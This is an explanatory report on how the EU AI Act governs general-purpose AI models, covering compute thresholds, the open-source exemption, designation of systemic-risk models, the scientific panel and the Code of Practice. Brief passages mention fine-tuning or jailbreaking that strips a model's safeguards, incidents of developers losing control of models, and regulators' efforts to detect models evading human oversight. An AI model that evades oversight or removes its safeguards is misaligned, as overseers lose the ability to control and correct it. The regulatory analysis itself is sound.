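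The AI Office had proposed fixed thresholds for everyone, along with a rule for modifications that push a model's total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. The Commission dropped that rule. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the modified model exceeds the Act's threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative criterion the second company is not the modified model's provider. To treat it as the provider, the Commission would have to apply the underlying test and show that systemic risk had changed significantly.

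If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of Article 55.

Compute is also a poor guide to some dangerous changes, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative by Hacker and Holweg, who classify modifications by type. They treat system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. This would catch more of the changes that matter for safety, but it would also classify as providers many small firms that can now rule out that status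 with one calculation. The Commission's approach leaves the original provider to anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment.

Two further rules affect who is a provider. A company that uses its own model only internally is still treated as placing it on the market if the process it is used for is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

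### Limits of the open-source exemption

Many models that developers call "open" do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The Commission allows proportionate, safety-related limits on use, and user verification that does not discriminate unfairly. The AI Office had allowed neither in the working paper.

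A developer also loses the open-source exemption if it charges for the model indirectly, whether by requiring users to buy support to get access, by offering the model only on its own platform with paid access or paid advertisements, or by making access depend on collecting personal data for anything other than security. It may still sell optional services. Even a fully open release needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data.

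### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the provider knows that it will. Providers often know this in advance. Companies allocate chips and budgets before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the run begins. The company planning the 400-billion-parameter model could do the calculation above once it settles the design, and would then have to notify the Commission even if training had not started. It would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it reached the number.

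A provider whose compute estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life, including after release. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and may fine the provider.

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and compare it with the most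 advanced models at the time of notification. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore have a better case in late 2026 than a year earlier.

A provider can also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. Citing safeguards does not help this argument because, in the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good mitigations still poses the risks that Article 55 requires its provider to manage.

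Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Contesting does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments under Article 52(3), the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so a provider with a strong case may still have to comply for months. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

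### ESM3 and the gap for biology models

The language requirement excludes models that work with biological data. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this exclusion is a mistake. ESM3 is a model for designing proteins from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an interface with safety filters.

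Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They admit that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them experimentally. Their legal argument is that the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within a single field, and that ESM3 might perform a wide range of distinct tasks because it designs proteins, predicts their structure and annotates their functions. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models, gives biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs.

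They argue that the Commission then resolved the ambiguity against covering such models. It justified the language criterion by saying that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which plainly refers to human language. It also listed models of "physical systems" among its examples of models out of scope. The Commission can't easily bring ESM3 into scope by designating it, because it can designate only general-purpose models as having systemic risk.

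The paper probably misstates the smallest version's training compute, which affects its proposed remedy. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the Commission's threshold, but it also reports 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, which by the standard formula give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the small downloadable model, which is the paper's main concern, meets neither the compute threshold nor the language requirement. Removing the language requirement, as the paper proposes, would then cover the large version, which already has safety filters, but not the small one, which doesn't, unless the Commission also made an exception to the compute threshold for the small one.

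Good arguments support the narrow reading. Parliament and Council chose to regulate *general-purpose* models, and in ordinary usage a tool that works only on proteins is specialised, however many protein tasks it can do. Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples of flexible content. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this does not settle the question, since a general language model can also read and write them. A wider test would also cover many scientific models from small laboratories, which would then need copyright policies and training summaries that do little for biosecurity. The danger is also disputed. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and colleagues, who argued in early 2025 that biological tools were unlikely to add much real-world risk.

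The narrow reading seems easier to defend given the wording of the definition. It still leaves a gap, because a specialised model could help someone make a weapon without being general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues' other remedies address that gap more directly. Parliament and Council could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose, or the EU could cover biological models through export controls or its proposed Biotech Act. Amending the AI Act would be slow, and export controls would do little about misuse inside the EU.

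### What legal weight the guidelines have

The Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. If a company brought a dispute over a narrow coding model to the Court, the judges would ask whether the model met the definition in Article 3(63). They could use the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP as guidance but would not have to apply it.

The guidelines constrain the Commission more than they constrain companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a competition case about fines, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of practice, and cannot depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. This principle may not fully apply to the guidelines, because the Commission has less discretion over the meaning of a legal definition than over the size of a fine. Still, the Commission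 can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it would struggle to prove negligence against a company that had followed the Commission's published method.

In practice, companies treat the numbers as rules. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the guidelines technically non-binding but of "immense practical importance". When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it assumed that providers had already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

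The Commission promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology made it necessary, but no revised version had appeared by December 2026. In May 2026, the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the July 2025 text. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has added explanations in a separate set of questions and answers, based partly on webinars with companies. One passage of the guidelines is out of date because it describes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice, a power that has since been abolished.

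## The compute threshold and the power to change it

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

A model below the threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, because the definition compares its capabilities with those of the most advanced models, regardless of training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models on the market would count as a model with systemic risk, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. But no presumption would apply, so the Commission would need evaluations to prove the match. Moving the threshold therefore mainly changes who has the burden of proof and which companies can tell from their training compute alone that the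 duties apply to them.

The presumption may also cover only part of what Article 51 requires. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the article as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, so compute above 10^25 FLOP would establish only the capabilities. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for this argument, since a provider may concede that its model is among the most capable and still deny that it poses a systemic risk.

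### Why the legislature used compute

A regulator that wants to act before a model's release needs a measure that is available by then. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using training compute. They argue that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can calculate it early, and that outsiders can in principle check it. They recommend using it to pick out models for further scrutiny rather than to measure how dangerous a model is.

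Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote a later study with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It adds that using more compute costs more, so a compute threshold mostly affects well-funded companies. It also cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs went with better prediction of the next token, the basic task developers train them on.

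Erben and colleagues report that compute only weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks, and does not reliably predict its performance on a single task. This is a problem for the AI Act because several of the dangers it covers depend on particular skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run with fairly little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, mostly to improve its reasoning.

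Parliament and Council settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Erben and colleagues think the figure was probably meant to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones of that time. In effect, those were GPT-4 and its few early rivals, and the threshold was just below the compute used to train them. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI training, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo, and that Google used 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Inflection, a smaller American company, reported 1 × 10^25 for Inflection-2.

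The largest known training run in 2023 used five times the threshold. As of September 2026, the largest known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold would bring the ratio back to about its 2023 level.

### Duty or choice

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. The quotation is from the text on the AI Act website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

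Taken literally, this is a duty to make an update once one is necessary, but the Commission tends to describe it as a power. In its general answers about the Act, the Commission lists the compute threshold among the parts that "can be adapted" (European Commission, 2025). In the same list, it says it must review the high-risk uses in Annex III every year. The Act sets no such timetable for the threshold.

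France or Germany might argue that the condition is already met. High-impact capabilities are by definition those of the most advanced models, but in late 2026 the threshold still covers GPT-4, which is far behind them. A presumption that is wrong about a growing share of the models it covers arguably no longer reflects the state of the art.

The two examples in Article 51(3) support opposite changes to the threshold. More efficient hardware lets companies buy more compute for the same money, which favours a higher threshold if the aim is to follow the frontier. Better algorithms let them reach a given capability with less compute, which favours a lower threshold if the aim is to keep covering models with that capability. The article doesn't specify which effect should prevail. EU courts usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it makes a manifest error, so a court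 might order the Commission to take a position but would be very unlikely to tell it to choose 10^26. The Commission probably has a duty to keep the threshold under review and act on its conclusions, with wide discretion over what it concludes.

The power over benchmarks has received less attention. The Commission could use a delegated act to specify tests for high-impact capabilities without changing the compute figure. Deleting the compute presumption altogether would probably take a new law, since a power to amend a threshold is hard to read as a power to abolish it.

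### The review since 2025

In February 2025, before the threshold applied to anyone, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) were undermining it.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption, so they probably wanted an easier or clearer way to do so. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law, which became the Digital Omnibus.

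Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission would brief member states about its plans on 18 September 2025, at a meeting of the AI Board, the body of national representatives that advises on the Act. That meeting seems to have been postponed. The Commission lists no Board meeting in September, and the next one took place on 24 October.

In the same month, the Commission published the Joint Research Centre's study, one of six by outside experts. According to the European Commission (2025), the experts worked closely with the AI Office. In the study, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. These recommendations did not bind the Commission, which states in the study that the views are not its own.

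The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but had not committed to a change by April, when Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Parliament and Council did not change the threshold in the Omnibus that summer.

As of 5 December 2026, the public record contains no proposed or adopted delegated act on the threshold, which is still 10^25. The AI Board, whose tasks include discussing draft delegated acts, has met six times since the briefing was due, most recently on 18 November 2026.

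*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports compute thresholds, cites the Commission's delegated power as an example of how regulators can revise thresholds quickly, without full parliamentary approval. The procedure is fairly quick, but it does not require the Commission to start a revision.

Twice-yearly changes would be hard to fit into the procedure anyway. The objection period alone lasts three to six months, and Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles every six months. A new threshold could be out of date by a factor of two when it took effect, unless the Commission had allowed for that growth.

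### How many models each figure covers

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and could not rule out another 22. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the count is a minimum. Epoch AI counts all versions built on one large training run as a single model, much as the Commission does.

For 25 of the 33, Epoch gives a figure. Only two of these exceed 10^26, and one of the two is doubtful:

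| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Uncertain; Epoch's range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
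| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |

A tenfold increase would therefore remove the presumption from 23 of the 25. Those 23 include every Chinese model on the list and both models from the French company Mistral, the only European developer listed. The eight entries without a figure include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of these could be above or below 10^26.

Many of the figures are rough because companies rarely publish their training compute. Where Epoch had no better information, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

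There is no comparable list for late 2026. Epoch's summary from September adds Grok 4 to the models above 10^26, but the other available figures are mostly projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the current threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

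The middle forecast of 30 may be too high. It was based on the assumption that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times the largest run Epoch AI knew of. There may be larger undisclosed runs. But Epoch also found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and that compute for the best models had grown more slowly than expected. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

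### Raising the figure

Supporters of a higher threshold point to the AI Office's limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch's 2025 list, and each serious evaluation needs several specialists. Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and concentrate on those. They expect that many of the others, including previous-generation models, pose no systemic risk, so spending time on them would leave less for the models that might.

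Cost is the other main argument. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold at the same level of 10^25. He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a low threshold protects the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. France could make the same argument for Mistral, which competes with much richer American companies.

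In early 2025, Anthropic said in a statement on Willison's blog (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch estimates that the model used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same price per operation, reaching 10^25 would have cost about ten million dollars. A university group or small start-up would rarely spend that much on one run, so the threshold did not affect them in 2025. The argument that it affects smaller developers is already fair for mid-sized companies, and it gets stronger every year as compute gets cheaper.

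### Keeping it

The argument for leaving the threshold alone is that developers keep getting more capability out of each operation. McCandlish's statement is the most direct evidence. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at that level would remove the presumption from models that a leading laboratory released this year, though its largest models may still exceed it. When Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 in 2025, they expected it to separate frontier models from older ones, but it may now exclude some frontier models.

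Models could also be dangerous well below either threshold, as Qureshi and colleagues argue about the protein-design model ESM3. ESM3 is already below the present threshold, so it is a poor argument against raising it, but it does show that compute is a poor measure of specialised dangers.

Supporters of keeping the threshold at 10^25 can also argue that setting it too high is worse than setting it too low. If the presumption wrongly covers an old or weak model, its provider can contest it, at some expense. If a dangerous model falls below a higher threshold, its provider might never notify the Commission, which would then have to discover the model itself. Providers would still be legally required to notify the Commission of a model that matches the most advanced ones, but a company can dispute whether its model matches GPT-6 far more easily than whether it used 10^25 operations.

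A higher threshold would no longer bring the EU into line with American federal rules. *Beyond Training* records that the US executive order requiring reports on models above 10^26 FLOP has been revoked.

Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues ask the regulator whether it is meant to identify new models at the frontier or to cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability. The threshold would have to rise with the largest training runs to serve the first purpose, but fall as algorithms improve to serve the second, which would cover more models every year. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and this fits the first purpose better. That supports some increase in the threshold, but not 10^26 in particular.

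One method in their study would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that is Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only four of the 25 models with a figure on Epoch's list are clearly above that, and two more are right on it. Even this smaller increase would leave GPT-4 and both Mistral models below the threshold. But EconoTimes gives about 10^27 FLOP for the leading models, which would put the threshold at about 10^26. The method therefore depends on figures that companies mostly don't disclose. The AI Office is better placed than outsiders to apply it, because providers have to report their compute estimates when they notify the Office.

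### Replacing compute with tests

The law defines high-impact capabilities by what models can do, so testing those capabilities directly would seem natural. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the compute thresholds as one-dimensional and a significant departure from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. Under that approach, companies that reach the same capability by different technical routes should face the same rules.

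One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* shows how a test might work. Researchers collect many models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical method called principal components analysis can reduce the scores to one or a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. The regulator can then classify any model that reaches the level of the most advanced models on that scale. This cut-off would move as the most advanced models improve, as the Act's definition does, and an efficient model would not avoid classification just because it used little compute.

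The main problem with a regime based only on tests is that it would give the AI Office months less warning. The compute figure lets a provider notify the Commission before training starts, when there is no model to test. A model's score also depends on how it was prompted and what tools it had, and a provider that wants to stay out of the systemic-risk class has little reason to seek its model's best score. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also argues that evaluations should not be the primary threshold because they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. Compute accounts for those risks even less well, but it at least does not give the impression that someone has checked for them.

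These problems are much smaller if tests supplement the compute threshold, which is roughly what Heim and Koessler suggest and what Article 51(3) allows. In one delegated act, the Commission could raise the threshold to between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 and name the benchmarks it will use to judge models below it. Older models would lose the presumption, and providers of efficient new models could check them against a published standard. It is less certain that the Commission could also attach a presumption to a benchmark score, because Article 51(2) creates one only for compute. Without such a presumption, the Commission would still have to prove its case for each model below the threshold.

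## Designating individual models, and the scientific panel that can raise an alert

The Commission can designate an individual model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from a panel of independent experts. Recital 111 describes this power as a complement to the compute threshold.

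The word "impact" makes the designation test broader than a test of capability. Recital 111 supports designating a model because of its reach in the EU market. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so if the Commission designated a mid-range model for its popularity alone, the provider would have a reasonable case for challenging the decision in court.

### Seven criteria without weights

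Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, time or energy of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text to image or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each;
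- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a model need not score highly on every criterion. Under the annex's only numerical threshold, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This threshold is low for a market of some 30 million businesses, but the presumption covers only reach, and the Commission must still weigh the other criteria.

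The first three criteria measure the size of the model and its training. A small model that is unusually capable for its size will score low on all three. The compute threshold misses the same models, so these criteria do not help to catch them. Counting registered users also works badly for open models, which people can download and run without registering.

Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the criteria by delegated act. For example, the Commission could name benchmarks for cyberattacks or count downloads alongside registered users. Until it does so, it can still designate models under the existing annex, but providers have little basis for predicting its decisions.

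A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The provider must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as evidence that newer models are far more capable than its own. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to ask the EU courts to annul it, normally within about two months.

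### How the Commission set up the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, dated 7 March 2025, was the first implementing act in this area. It allows the scientific panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission sets the number after consulting the AI Board and selects members through an open call. It must appoint one to three nationals of each EU member state and of each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

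Panel members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including any involving close family, and update the declaration when something changes. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Article 68 of the Act also forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone.

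The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative receive only expenses.

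### Requesting information and voting on an alert

The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but it can ask for them through a rapporteur, the member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a particular task. With the support of at least a third of the panel, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request the documents. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do the task without them and is asking for no more than it needs. Once the request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide, and it must give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors, normally two, may see any documents the company supplies, and only for a limited time.

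These rules fit badly with the rules on alerts. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but the regulation does not oblige the Commission to appoint a rapporteur for an alert it did not ask for. Without a rapporteur, members cannot request documents. Issuing the alert then takes a majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. At least 28 of those 31 members would normally have to vote without seeing the confidential evidence.

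To issue an alert under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The alert must give a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation, while Article 51 refers to alerts in general. The mismatch probably matters little, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

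Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to open an inquiry or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The AI Office must inform the AI Board before starting an inquiry, which can involve requesting information, evaluating the model or asking the provider to take corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline for designation.

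### The members and their work so far

The Commission took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. It announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. That was almost fifteen months after the regulation and two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

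The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Other members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The European Commission's list of members includes at least one national of every EU member state. Eleven members, one fewer than the maximum, come from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Most members work in academia, and ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers.

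The Commission describes the panel's expertise mostly in technical terms, such as capability evaluation, cyber risk and compute measurement, but its members also include law professors such as Michèle Finck. A few members come from organisations that work closely with AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI before release. The regulation restricts the jobs and contracts that experts themselves can hold, but when the contract is with an expert's organisation, the secretariat has to judge from the declaration of interests whether there is a conflict.

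On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models and whether people will still be able to monitor models as they advance. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel held its next regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. Members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists no opinions or recommendations.

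None of these official accounts mentions a qualified alert or the designation of a model. A designation would be hard to keep secret, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. An alert could more easily go unnoticed, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but does not mention publishing alerts.

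### From a first concern to a decision

Suppose in 2027 a company sells access to a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. It is mediocre at most tasks, so the company believes the model does not match the most advanced ones and has not notified the Commission. On 1 March a panel member tests the public version and finds that it can break into a simulated corporate network without help, about as well as the best models.

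Several members start work on an alert and want to see the company's own security tests. The Commission agrees to appoint a rapporteur. On 22 March, 20 members, the required third, authorise a request for the test results, and on 5 April the AI Office approves it. The company replies on 3 May. On 24 May, 31 members vote to issue an alert, on the ground that the model poses a concrete risk at Union level.

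The AI Office then has until 7 June to respond. It informs the AI Board and asks the company for further documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model to find out, among other things, whether the company should have notified the Commission.

By late summer the Commission has its evidence and turns to Annex XIII. The model's parameters, data and compute all count against designation. Two facts support it: the model has 12,000 registered business users in the EU, which triggers the presumption about reach, and it can plan and carry out attacks with very little supervision. The company responds to a draft decision by arguing that excellence in one field is not "equivalent" to the broad abilities of a frontier model. The Commission would probably win that argument, because it has evidence of both capability and reach. With only 500 business users the case would be much closer.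 If the model could only hack, the Commission could not designate it, because it would not be general-purpose, a problem that also arises with ESM3.

If the Commission designates the model on 13 September, the company takes on the duties in Article 55 and can request reassessment from 13 March 2028. The process will have taken six and a half months. The panel could have saved about nine weeks by voting in March on the public test alone, but its alert would have been weaker. The Commission could also have designated the model without an alert from the panel.

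Technical testing can go much faster than this. The UK AI Security Institute published extensive tests of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days, according to an analysis by Farrell described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. But the British approach relies on companies' goodwill. Farrell recommends combining that kind of expertise with the EU's legal powers, partly by strengthening the scientific panel.

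### What an alert can force the Commission to do

In the example, the AI Office could also have closed the alert on 7 June. The regulation requires it to give reasons if it refuses a request for information from 20 members, but not if it closes an alert from 31. The regulation also does not require it to tell the AI Board that it has closed an alert. Members who disagreed could say so publicly only if they disclosed nothing confidential.

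There are good reasons to let the Commission decide. An alert rests on suspicion, and part-time experts with little access to company documents will sometimes be wrong. Designation also brings duties that the Commission can enforce with large fines, so an institution answerable to Parliament and the courts should be responsible for it. But these reasons don't justify letting the AI Office close an alert without saying why. It could easily give the panel and the AI Board a written explanation and publish a short version without the technical details.

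The panel's limited access to information is harder to fix. Members can test any model that is open to the public, and if three of them ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside experts or companies. For a model that a company uses only internally or offers to a few customers, members would depend almost entirely on what the AI Office agreed to request. Opening confidential files to all 60 members would create security risks. Letting the members who prepare an alert choose their own rapporteur would be safer, and it would stop the Commission from blocking a request by not appointing one.

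The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including the evaluation organisation METR, to help regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. Those specialists work under contract to the Commission, whereas the panel can raise a subject the Commission would prefer to avoid. But two weeks is not long for the AI Office's small evaluation unit to check a serious claim about cyberattacks, so it would often respond even to a well-founded alert by first asking for more information.

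Designation has mattered little so far, partly because the best-known models very probably exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it might have to designate many strong models just below the new figure every year, using a procedure that the legislature designed for exceptions.

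## How the Code of Practice was made and what legal force it has

Providers of models with systemic risk have to work out what the four duties in Article 55 mean in practice, and the Code of Practice is the most detailed guide available. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Outside experts wrote the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it.

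### Who drafted it

Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Together with the AI Board, the Office must aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the measures for managing them. Providers and national authorities have a larger role than other participants. The AI Office may invite them to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

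The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and admitted nearly 1,000, including model developers, companies that build on models, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. Their first meeting was held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's March 2025 account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. There were four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, and three on assessing systemic risk, mitigating it by technical means, and governing it inside companies.

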